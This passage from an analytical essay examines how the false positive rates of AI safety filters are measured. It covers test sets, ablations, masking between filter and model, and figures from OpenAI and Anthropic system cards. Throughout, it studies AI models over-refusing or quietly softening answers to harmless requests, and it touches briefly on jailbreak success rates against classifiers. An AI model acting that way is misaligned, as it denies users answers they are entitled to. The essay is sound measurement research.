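Open refusals were rare. Mahomed and colleagues searched the output for "copyright" and for phrases such as "cannot fulfill". They found 43 matches among GPT-4's 3,309 responses and none in GPT-3.5's. Several of the published examples concern copyright or length rather than harm, and GPT-4 still wrote a script in 34 of the 43 cases. It first declined to write one episode of *Sex Education* because the material might be explicit, then produced a full script under a new title. If self-censorship explains much of the gap between the models and human writers, it must mostly consist of softening or omitting content, which a search for refusals would miss.

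The two models are a better-matched pair because they worked from the same synopses. GPT-4's flag rate was about 8% lower than GPT-3.5's in relative terms, a much smaller drop than the 29% reduction in undesired content that OpenAI had reported. The difference is larger in the share of episodes with at least one flagged script, which was 46.6% for GPT-3.5 and 35.4% for GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 had more chances to be flagged because it wrote two scripts per synopsis, while GPT-4 wrote only one.

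None of these figures is a false positive rate. The endpoint flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG and 71% of those rated TV-14, which are harmless by broadcasters' standards. But OpenAI's description of the violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so by that standard a flag on a crime drama is correct. The study is good evidence that the endpoint was poorly suited to fiction, and weaker evidence about how much the models censored themselves. It would also be hard to repeat, because OpenAI replaced the endpoint's model within weeks and the old version apparently can't be run any more.

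### Fixed sets of harmless requests

Another approach is to reuse the same text instead of regenerating it. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The team wrote the safe ones by hand to sound dangerous, for example by asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, is far larger and was built mostly automatically. Language models wrote harmful requests, rewrote them as harmless ones that still sound alarming, and then voted on whether the results were harmless.

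A fixed test set holds D constant in FPR(F, D). The filter is tested on the same 250 sentences however often the developer retrains the generator, so if its FPR changes, the filter or its threshold has changed. This may not be true of filters that take the generator's internal activations as input, because retraining the generator can change the activations that the same sentence produces.

In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a filter of that kind from Alibaba. They kept the underlying model frozen while training the filter, so the gap doesn't affect their results. They tested six versions, along with filters from other developers, on XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets meant to represent ordinary traffic: Alpaca, which contains instructions written mostly by a language model, and WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT. The table gives the share of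 items each filter flagged.

| Items | WildGuard | YuFeng-XGuard | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard-Gen | PGuard, six versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest requests | 1.1% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 12.9% | 10.1–17.8% |
| OR-Bench requests | 8.6% | 0.3% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 2.2–17.7% |
| Alpaca requests | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2–0.6% |
| WildChat requests | 5.5% | 10.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% | 7.0–9.6% |
| XSTest answers | 0.4% | 0.7% | 21.8% | 1.8% | 1.4–2.4% |
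| OR-Bench answers | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 6.5–12.3% |
| Alpaca answers | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.1–0.2% |
| WildChat answers | 1.4% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 3.9% | 4.4–5.4% |

Lin and colleagues summarise the ordinary traffic by averaging PGuard's flag rates on Alpaca and WildChat, which gives 3.69% to 5.05% for requests and 2.32% to 2.80% for answers. These averages describe neither set well, because every version of PGuard flagged WildChat requests at least 13 times as often as Alpaca requests.

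Which filter looks best also depends on the test set. WildGuard flagged far fewer XSTest requests than YuFeng-XGuard did, but far more OR-Bench requests. The two filters evidently respond differently to the hand-written puns in XSTest and the machine-rewritten threats in OR-Bench.

Both sets are stress tests with deliberately artificial wording. PGuard flags XSTest requests at least 25 times as often as Alpaca requests, so an XSTest score doesn't measure the share of ordinary users a filter would turn away. XSTest is also small. Llama-Guard 3's 2.8% is 7 requests out of 250, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 1% to 6%.

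OR-Bench uses a vote among language models to decide which requests are harmless. If those models make the same mistakes as a filter, they will exclude the harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags, and the benchmark will understate the filter's false positive rate.

Some popular test sets contain no harmless items, so an average across sets can hide an increase in wrong flags. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter rule for their small filter that let a second classifier turn a pass into a flag. F1 rose by 4.3 and 3.2 points on two sets made up entirely of harmful requests, where a wrong flag is impossible, but fell by 4.0 points on OpenAI's moderation set, which is mostly harmless. The average over five sets rose by 0.7 points, and they made the stricter rule the default.

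### Who wrote the answers?

XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of requests. To test an output filter on them, a tester must choose a model to write the answers, and the resulting test set will always reflect how cautious that model was.

In Case B, the filter's false positive rate was about ten times lower on the trained generator's answers than on the starting model's. A fixed test set built from the trained generator's answers would keep giving that low rate, however the deployed generator changed.

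This makes PGuard's results on answers hard to interpret. It flagged 10% to 18% of XSTest requests but only about 2% of the answers. The answers may make the innocent meaning plain, since a reply about stopping a computer program is obviously about computers, or the model that wrote them may have avoided anything alarming. The two rates alone don't show which explanation is right. WildChat raises the same doubt, because the answers in the original collection came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful. If Lin and colleagues scored those answers, the rate on a franker model's answers to the same users could well be higher. Having a reference generator answer the requests would settle the question, but it would require building and labelling a new answer set.

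A filter can also be built to favour refusals. Zaratiana and colleagues' filter marks an answer as safe whenever it recognises the answer as a refusal, regardless of its safety classifier's output. Recognised refusals therefore can't be false positives, so a generator that refuses more harmless requests lowers the filter's observed FPR, even if it has never been trained against that filter.

### Disputed labels

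The false positive rate measured on a fixed set depends on how accurate the set's labels are. Zaratiana and colleagues read through a selection of their filter's errors on five sets of requests and found many of the labels doubtful. Annotators had marked "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, along with a question about the size of a fatal dose. The filter flagged both, so both counted as false positives. In other cases the filter was wrong, such as when it flagged a question about charging for a newsletter as a sign of crime and a remark about someone's email inbox as a privacy violation.

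Missing context is part of the problem. Some items are fragments of longer conversations, such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators labelled unsafe after reading the whole exchange. A filter that sees only the fragment can match their labels only by chance.

The researchers conclude that their filter's true FPR is lower than the benchmarks suggest. That may be right, but they were judging their own filter, they give no counts, and they reviewed only cases where the filter and the label disagreed. Such a review can only improve the filter's measured performance. Suppose a set has 1,000 items labelled harmless, of which the filter flags 100, and a reviewer decides that 30 of those are really harmful. The FPR falls from 10% to 70 in 970, or 7.2%. Now suppose the filter also flagged 40 harmless items that annotators had wrongly labelled harmful. The filter and the label agree on these,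 so nobody reviews them. Correcting those labels too would raise the FPR to 110 in 1,010, or 10.9%, above the original 10%.

Ordinary traffic treated as benign can also contain harmful items. Some of the WildChat requests that filters flag are probably harmful, so those percentages are flag rates, not FPRs. Even Alpaca may contain a few harmful answers. A version of PGuard built on a larger model flagged 0.215% of Alpaca's answers. When Lin and colleagues ran YuFeng-XGuard on those flagged answers, it flagged 16 of them, which is about a quarter of the flagged answers and 0.056% of all the answers. Those 16 could be harmful answers or mistakes that both filters make, and a person would have to read them to tell which.

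## Ablation studies: separating the filter's refusals from the model's

An ablation study removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Suppose a product receives 100 harmless requests. Its safety filter would block 10 of them if the model answered everything, and the model would refuse 8 if there were no filter. Six requests are in both groups.

| | Filter would block | Filter would pass | Total |
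|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Model answers | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Adding the filter raised the number of users who go without an answer from 8 to 12, so its marginal block rate is 4%. Its standalone block rate, the share it would block if the model refused nothing, is 10%.

### Marginal and standalone cost

An operator deciding whether to run this filter with this model needs to know how many harmless requests the filter blocks that the model would have answered. The six users whom the model would have refused anyway are no worse off when the filter blocks them too. Sharma and colleagues' 0.5% limit likewise applies only to the false positives that the filter adds.

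The filter's standalone false positive rate matters to anyone comparing filters or planning to change the model. If the developer retrains the model to answer all 8 requests it used to refuse, the share of harmless requests that only the filter blocks rises from 4% to 10%, even though the filter is unchanged. *The Alignment Waltz* reports this kind of rise for Llama Guard 4 on OR-Bench-Hard.

For a filter that reads answers, the two costs correspond to the observed and reference FPR. Refusals count as harmless answers. If the filter passes all of them, it wrongly flags 4 of the deployed model's 100 answers and 10 of the reference generator's 100. For a filter that reads only requests, both FPRs are 10%, and only the marginal cost depends on the model.

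The model also has a marginal effect, which is 2% here. The two marginal effects add up to 6%, only half of what users lose. The sum leaves out the six requests that both parts refuse, because removing either part alone wouldn't get those users an answer.

### Masking by order

A product's log usually attributes each refusal to whichever part acted first, so it doesn't show when the other part would have refused too. Of 12 refused requests, for example, 4 might trigger only the filter, 2 only the model, and 6 both. If the filter reads requests before the model does, the log shows 10 filter blocks and 2 model refusals. If the filter reads the model's answers instead, the log shows 8 model refusals and 4 filter blocks. The filter's share of the same 12 refusals is 83% in the first log and 33% in the second.

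*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, may contain an example of a model's self-censorship hiding its filter's false positives. Unit 42 sent 1,000 harmless prompts through three commercial platforms, using the same language model behind each and setting every filter to its strictest level. The input filters blocked 1, 6 and 131 prompts, and 95 of the 131 were mathematics questions. The output filters blocked 0, 2 and 0 answers. Unit 42 attributes the low output figures largely to the model's own training, because an output filter has nothing to block when the model either helps harmlessly or refuses.

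That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from these prompts. Most were about photography, general knowledge, mathematics or Python code, and a content filter would find little to flag in answers on those subjects, even from a helpful-only model. Running the same prompts through a less cautious model would show how many output blocks the model's caution had prevented.

Masking also affects measurements of how much harm a filter catches. In OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the company's first video generator, the input checks stopped 97.25% of violating samples in the nudity category and the whole system stopped 97.59%. The output checks added only 0.34 percentage points, or about one sample in a set of roughly 200, because they could only add samples that the input checks had missed. They might catch many more on their own, but the card gives no figure for that.

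As long as each part only blocks or passes requests, adding a filter can't cause more false refusals than the filter produces alone. That limit doesn't hold when one part changes another part's input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around small open models. One added a cautionary instruction, and another sent the model several altered copies of the request. Based on tests of each safeguard alone, the full set should have refused 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The researchers had set every adjustable threshold to block just 1% of a collection of general instructions, so the thresholds were also a poor guide to the total.

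### The filter's share of refusals

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether the filter or the model refused a request. When the study's filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed refusal text and the model never receives the request. The researchers count every response that exactly matches this text as a filter block. They then use a language model to judge which of the remaining responses are refusals, and attribute those to the model being tested. Looser matching would count some of the model's refusals as filter blocks, because models often refuse in similar words. The method works on stored responses, so it requires no new runs.

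The study tested two open models behind the guard model WildGuard, using harmful requests in three settings. The settings differed only in what the guard could read: nothing of the request, a disguised version of it, or the plain wording behind the disguise.

| What the guard could read | Guard blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of the request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
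| The disguised version | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain wording | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A live guard doesn't have access to the plain wording of a disguised request, so the 99% applies only to evaluations that supply that wording. A repeat of the experiment gave almost the same counts where the guard had some readable text. The bottom row is also a clear case of masking. The models' refusals fell to about 1 because the guard passed only 2 in 100 requests on to them.

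Zhang and colleagues stress that a filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. In one example from their appendix, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 undisguised harmful requests to each of two models, which was 84% of all refusals with InternVL3 and 89% with Pixtral. The guard reduced Pixtral's harmful responses from 45 to 9. InternVL3 gave 5 harmful responses in 100 with or without the guard, so it would have refused most of the blocked requests itself.

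When the filter blocks a harmless request, the user loses an answer only if the model would have given one, and a count of blocks doesn't show whether it would have.

### Ordinary and difficult harmless requests

The same researchers ran three guards on two sets of 100 harmless requests from OR-Bench, one of ordinary requests and one of requests selected to be hard for safety systems.

| Guard | Ordinary harmless requests blocked | Difficult harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
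|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13 | 78 | 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 10 | 81 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 14 | 76 | 99 |

WildGuard blocked six times as many difficult requests as ordinary ones. Each set had only 100 requests, so from sampling error alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim that WildGuard blocks difficult requests more often, but they don't vouch for the measured rates.

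These figures measure each guard alone, because the guards process only the request and the model's behavior can't affect their classifications. They don't show how many refusals each guard adds to a particular model's own. The two measures probably differ most on the difficult set, since Lee and colleagues found that cautious models also refuse many such prompts. A developer who measures added refusals on a set like this could therefore make a very strict filter appear to cause few refusals by pairing it with a very cautious model.

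### Softened answers

Softened answers also distort an ablation that counts only refusals. In the earlier example of 100 requests, suppose the filter reads answers. The model still refuses 8 requests, but it now answers 3 of the 4 remaining problem requests so vaguely that the filter passes them, and the filter blocks only 1 answer. An ablation would find that the filter adds 1 percentage point to the refusal rate, although 12 users don't get a full answer and the filter would still block 10% of requests if the model answered them all in full.

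*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning weakens safety training, suggests that answers between refusal and compliance are common. The researchers checked whether each of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts matched a known refusal pattern and whether Llama Guard 3 rated it unsafe. The two checks disagreed on 9,653 answers. In 92% of those cases, Llama Guard rated the answer safe although it contained no recognisable refusal.

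That is nearly a tenth of all the answers, but it doesn't measure how often the model softened its response. Fine-tuning can make a model incoherent, so some of these answers may be nonsense. The prompts were also harmful, and a model may soften its answers to harmless prompts much less often.

Zhang and colleagues sorted responses to harmful requests into five categories: a guard block, a refusal, a harmful answer, a refusal followed by partial compliance, and a response that is neither harmful nor a refusal. Up to 9% of responses fell in the last category, which covers evasive, unhelpful and off-target answers. For harmless requests, that category would include every vague answer along with every good one. Separating them requires judging how complete each answer is, ideally by comparing it with a full answer to the same request.

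### Matched runs

To find out what a filter changes, a researcher has to run the system without it. In the worked example, a request filter blocks 10 requests, but removing it would give only 4 more users an answer. A researcher can't work out that 4 from counts taken only with the filter on.

Counting fixed block messages can also understate how many refusals a defence adds. SAGE, another defence in Zhang and colleagues' tests, wraps the user's message in instructions to check it for harm. On 100 harmless requests, it raised GPT-4o mini's refusals from 4 to 59 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11 to 91. The model wrote all of these refusals, so the count would attribute 0% of them to SAGE and miss the increase.

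The runs with and without a filter should use the same requests, model version, settings and judge. Even then, some of the difference between them may be noise. ECSO gives an idea of how much, because this defence does nothing unless the user attaches an image, so adding it on text requests amounts to running the undefended model again. With ECSO added, refusals of 100 harmless requests went from 12 to 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 20 to 21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while three other models' totals didn't change. The 3-point shift is almost as large as the 4-point increase in refusals from adding the filter in the example.

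Repeated sampling helps separate such noise from a real effect. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) retested six commercial models on prompts each had refused, drawing four new replies per prompt. Depending on the model, 9 to 144 prompts got a mixture of refusals and other replies. Jordan logged blocks by the providers' own filters separately so that they wouldn't be mistaken for changes in the models' behaviour.

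The main experiment in the same paper suggests that a refusal can change the rest of a conversation, which is a harder problem. Claude Opus 5 gave a critical opinion about some class of institution 29.3% of the time when asked directly, but 65.8% of the time after it had refused a more extreme version of the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. If a filter blocks an early message that the model would otherwise have refused in its own words, the model may respond differently to the user's next request than it would have after its own refusal. Tests that send one request at a time would miss this effect, so the harm a filter adds could be higher or lower than they indicate.

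### Layer-by-layer figures in system cards

Few developers publish enough to separate a filter's refusals of harmless requests from the model's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers image generation in ChatGPT, comes fairly close. The chat model can refuse first, then filters check the prompt, and other filters check the finished image. OpenAI measured how often the system refused requests that its policies allow, first with only the filters and then with the chat model's refusals included.

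| Test prompts | Filters only | Filters and chat model | Added by chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 5.9% | 14.4% | 8.5 points |
| Automated red-teaming | 10.1% | 17.0% | 6.9 points |
| Prompts reflecting real use | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3 points |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images (human) | 8.3% | 20.5% | 12.2 points |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images (automated) | 11.1% | 17.9% | 6.8 points |
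| Erotic images (human) | 8.8% | 11.6% | 2.8 points |
| Erotic images (automated) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.6 points |
| Instructions for illicit activities (automated) | 2.6% | 5.2% | 2.6 points |

(Red-teaming means deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. In the human tests on illicit activities, which had only 25 examples, the chat model added nothing.)

On the human red-teaming prompts, the chat model's refusals more than doubled the number of wrongly refused requests. The increase was largest for violent, abusive or hateful images, although OpenAI's policy generally allows violence in artistic and fictional work. The refusals also cut the rate of policy-violating output across all the human red-teaming prompts from 4.5% to 2.9%. On prompts reflecting real use, wrongful refusals were about twenty times rarer, so the red-teaming figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users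 are refused.

OpenAI kept the filters here and removed the chat model's refusals, so the comparison shows how many false positives the chat model adds to the filters'. Measuring how many the filters add would require a run with the chat model's refusals and no filters, but the published numbers give a range. If each part only blocks or passes a request, the chat model alone must have refused between 8.5% and 14.4% of the allowed human red-teaming requests. The filters therefore added between 0 and 5.9 percentage points to the false positive rate on those prompts.

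Even the 5.9% may be lower than the filters' real standalone cost. Removing open refusals doesn't undo any training that makes the generator draw milder pictures. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using a helpful-only version of the video model. OpenAI generated videos from thousands of adversarial prompts, ran the production filters over them and reported how often harmless videos got through. The wrongful block rates were:

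- 5.4% for self-harm
- 3.8% for nudity and sexual content, or 2.4% where the video used a person's likeness
- 3.0% for violence and gore
- 1.3% for political persuasion
- 0.9% for extremism and hate.

These are reference FPRs, though not labeled as such, and they are the best published among these cards. They apply to prompts that testers designed to cause trouble, so ordinary users probably meet fewer wrongful blocks. They also cover only the output stage, so any harmless prompts blocked before generation would be additional false positives. To show how many of the filter's errors the released model hides, OpenAI would need to publish the same rates for that model's own videos.

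OpenAI's 2026 cards for still images report only on adversarial prompts and harmful output, but *System Card: ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Thinking mode* (2026) does separate standalone from marginal detection. OpenAI scored every violating image with both a prompt filter and an image filter, so neither filter could mask what the other detected. The card covers a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before drawing.

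| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Caught by image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught only by image filter | 18.8% | 39.7% |
| Caught only by prompt filter | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

In thinking mode, each filter caught a smaller share of the violating images but added more to what the other caught. OpenAI had given this mode safe-completion training, which probably removed many of the blatant violations that both filters would have caught, leaving a larger proportion of subtle ones. Recall fell for a similar reason in Case B of the earlier example. The card has no matching figures for harmless images, so we can't tell whether false positives also became rarer.

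OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives less detail. For one of its two models, 77.0% of adversarial prompts led to a safe image, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that reached the user. The card classes every blocked prompt as an unsafe generation, so it counts a block as a success even if the prompt would have produced a harmless image.

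## Deployed systems: production flag rates and user reports

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are probably the best documented safety filters in commercial use. Two papers, published a year apart, give the share of real traffic that successive versions refused, from about 44% down to 0.036%. These figures do not form a single series, because the systems differ in what the filter targeted, which model it guarded and what counted as a refusal.

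### The first three systems

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set its thresholds to withstand attack, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then expanded the list of harmless topics that a language model uses to generate the filter's training examples, and recalibrated the thresholds. The improved version refused about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations.

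| System | Target | Guarded model | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four weapon types | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version | All four weapon types | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 1.74% of traffic |
| Narrow version | Chemical weapons | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 0.38 points more than the model alone |

Sharma and colleagues describe the first two rates as false-positive rates, although both are shares of all traffic. This makes little difference if very few Claude.ai users ask for help with weapons.

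The third rate is the increase over a model that already refuses some requests. It corresponds to about 19 conversations in which the model answered and the filter intervened, so sampling error alone would allow a true increase of about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The third filter also had a narrower target, so the drop from 1.74% to 0.38 points is weak evidence that the filter got better at telling harmless text from harmful text.

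### The cost for chemistry questions

The average over all traffic hides a much higher block rate for people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues took 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) answer them. The model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, which is about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic.

These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how many false positives the model's refusals could be hiding. The estimate assumes that all 1,000 queries were harmless, which is likely for most of them, though a language model selected them by topic. The model refused 36, so the output classifier had no full answers to check for those. The reference FPR on this set would be 3.4% if the classifiers would have passed full answers to all 36, and 7.0% if they would have blocked them all. Both figures assume that the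 model's other answers were complete. If it softened some of them and the classifiers would have blocked the fuller versions, the reference FPR could be higher still.

The filter's FPR was much higher on harder chemistry questions. It was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier didn't interpret the technical content well enough, and they found that larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives at the same level of robustness.

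An average can easily hide a rate like that. If one conversation in 200 resembled the GPQA questions, wrongly blocking 26% of them would add only 0.13 percentage points to the refusal rate an operator sees across all traffic, even though a working chemist would lose about a quarter of the answers.

The training data may have contributed. When Sharma and colleagues trained the chemical-weapons classifiers, they left out the "benign" examples from automated red-teaming because these were too similar to the harmful categories and made the data noisier. This was a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but it left the classifiers with fewer harmless examples that resembled harmful ones to learn from.

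### Helpful-only comparisons

For attacks, the same paper does separate the effect of the model's caution from that of the filter. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and about 14% of the time against the ordinary model. The helpful-only rate is low because many red-teamers had changed the questions so much that even this model didn't supply the forbidden detail. Adding the input classifier to the ordinary model cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

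Neither the test on production traffic nor the test on WildChat chemistry questions used a helpful-only model. The production sample came from ordinary Claude.ai conversations, and the chemistry test used answers from the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). So the paper shows how much harm the filter stops beyond what the model's own training stops, but not how many harmless answers the filter would block if the model wrote them all in full.

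### How the thresholds were set

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 points more than the unguarded model on multi-turn WildChat conversations
- at most 5 points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench
- at most 5% for the whole system on single-turn WildChat queries.

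The first two limits exclude requests that the model itself refuses. If the model refuses 40% of the OR-Bench requests, a filter could block all of those plus another 5%, for a standalone rate of 45%, and still meet the limit. If the model refuses only 10%, the filter could block at most 15%.

The third limit covers all refusals, whether by the model or the filter. If the model refuses 3% of single-turn queries, the filter can add only 2 percentage points. This protects users better, because the filter can add fewer refusals when the model refuses more. However, the limit misses softened answers, because they count as answers.

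A year later, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule. For most of their systems, they set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Their filters read the answer along with the request, so it matters which model wrote the answers. The paper doesn't specify whether they used the original WildChat answers, which came from ChatGPT, or had Claude answer the same requests.

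If the answers came from ChatGPT, the threshold reflects how cautious ChatGPT was when the conversations took place, and retraining Claude wouldn't change the text. If Claude generated fresh answers, a more cautious Claude would trigger fewer flags, and a developer aiming for a 0.1% flag rate could end up with a stricter filter. Neither set of answers would come from a reference generator.

The 0.1% target also didn't determine the refusal rate in production. Two of the systems used the target in the same way, but one refused 0.073% of production traffic and the other 0.038%.

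### The 0.05% flag rate

The final system in the second paper ran in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and flagged 0.05% of queries. A linear probe on the model's internal activations checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. It flagged fewer than 1 in 100 of the escalated exchanges.

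Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. The two numbers measure different things, so the apparent drop of almost 90% can't be taken at face value. The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations when the filter is added to a model, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the filter flags. If conversations averaged five queries and flags were spread evenly, flagging 0.05% of queries would mean flagging about 0.25% of conversations. The older filter also targeted only chemical weapons and guarded a different model.

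The second paper contains a better comparison, because it gives production refusal rates for four systems, including a new version of the older design.

| System | Guarded model in red-teaming | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
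| Probe plus classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

By this measure, the final system refused about a third less often than the older design, but more often than either of the systems in between. Its main advantages were that red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in it least often and that it needed only about 3.5% as much extra computing power as the older design.

Readers can't rank the filters by accuracy even from this table, because the guarded model changes from row to row. If Opus 4 softened its answers on sensitive subjects more than Sonnet 3.7 did, an exchange classifier would flag less of its traffic for that reason alone. There is no evidence that it did, but to rule out that explanation, someone would have to run all four filters on the same answers.

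The 0.05% in the last row is even more specific to one model, because the probe's weights are fitted to the activations of Sonnet 4.5. Guarding another model would require training another probe. The probe could also make self-censorship less effective at hiding errors, though neither paper tests this. If a model represents a dangerous topic internally while writing a vague answer, a probe might flag the exchange even though the text looks innocuous.

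Cunningham and colleagues mention that a similar probe on Sonnet 4 flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no figures. With all systems set to the same flag rate on WildChat, this would mean more of the probe's errors fell on scientists. The production figure doesn't show whether the combined system has the same bias.

### How much could Claude's caution hide?

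Even if every flag in that month's traffic was a mistake, only 1 query in 2,000 was wrongly flagged. If at most 1% of the exchanges were harmful, the observed FPR was at most about 0.0505%.

The limit doesn't apply to answers that Sonnet 4.5 withheld. Suppose it withheld a full, harmless answer on 1% of requests. If the filter would have flagged a tenth of those answers, the reference FPR would be about 0.15%, three times the observed rate. If the filter would have flagged 26%, as happened with the older filter and the GPQA questions, the reference FPR would be about 0.31%. If the filter would have passed them all, the reference FPR would be about the same as the observed rate.

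Neither paper, nor any of Anthropic's later announcements, shows that Claude's caution hides any of these classifiers' errors. Several details suggest that any such effect is smaller than in the experiments that trained a model directly on a guard's verdicts.

The papers don't describe training Claude to avoid text that the filter flags. Sharma and colleagues say one advantage of their method is that developers don't have to change the language model's fine-tuning. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues listed feeding the classifier's signals into the model's sampling as future work. Claude could still have learned to avoid some of the same text from Anthropic's general harmlessness training, but what it avoids would then match the filter's mistakes less closely, as in Case C of the earlier example.

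The filter and the model also seem to differ in what they treat as harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built from a Claude model with harmlessness training performed worse than classifiers built from a model without it. They suggest that the trained model might classify any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the filter's rules cover only chemical weapons. If so, Claude withholds some text that the filter would have passed. Users lose those answers too, but withholding them doesn't hide errors in the filter.

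Sharma and colleagues trained the filter's classifiers on helpful-only data and removed accidental refusals from it. This also suggests that the classifiers may cope reasonably well with frank, harmless text.

The chemistry results are the main reason for doubt. There the classifiers added about as many refusals as the model made on its own, so there were about as many possible hidden errors as visible ones. The 26% on GPQA also shows that the filter could be wrong very often on specialised material. If Claude tends to be vague on that material, production traffic would contain few of the answers that the filter handles worst.

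Newer models may refuse fewer benign requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal for the model itself, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics. Refusals by these models therefore probably hide fewer of the filter's false positives. But these results cover only refusals, and a model that answers a request can still leave out harmless material that the filter would have flagged.

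Filters that look for a topic are probably less affected by self-censorship. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent begin with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. A vague answer about a virus still concerns biology, so it would go on to the second, more careful classifier, as a detailed one would. The vagueness could cause errors only in that second step.

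### Claude Fable's filters in 2026

Anthropic's filters became much more noticeable in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. They covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, took over.

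That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, but a session can contain many queries, and much of the difference was deliberate. Anthropic later explained that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use the model sooner. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

A filter that blocks nearly everything on a subject can usually decide from the request, before the model writes anything, so the model's caution can do little to hide the filter's errors. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the classifiers screened each prompt before it reached Fable 5. Reviewers can collect the blocked requests and label them.

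In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that, after the same update, the filter fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

An 85% drop in all fallbacks is a different claim from an 85% drop in wrongful blocks. Suppose that 100 biology requests triggered the filter at launch, including 10 that it should still block. If all fallbacks fell by 85%, 15 remain, of which 10 are correct, so wrongful blocks fell from 90 to 5, or by 94%. If instead wrongful blocks fell by 85%, about 13 or 14 remain along with the 10 correct ones, so all fallbacks fell by about 76%. Both claims can be true only if nearly all the launch fallbacks were benign or if the claims describe different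 sets of requests.

The September figure for cybersecurity has a similar ambiguity. *Made with Fable 5.1* gives it once as 60% fewer false positives and once as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The filter was supposed to block these searches under the old rules. The change helps security professionals, but it doesn't mean that the classifier got better at recognising harmless requests.

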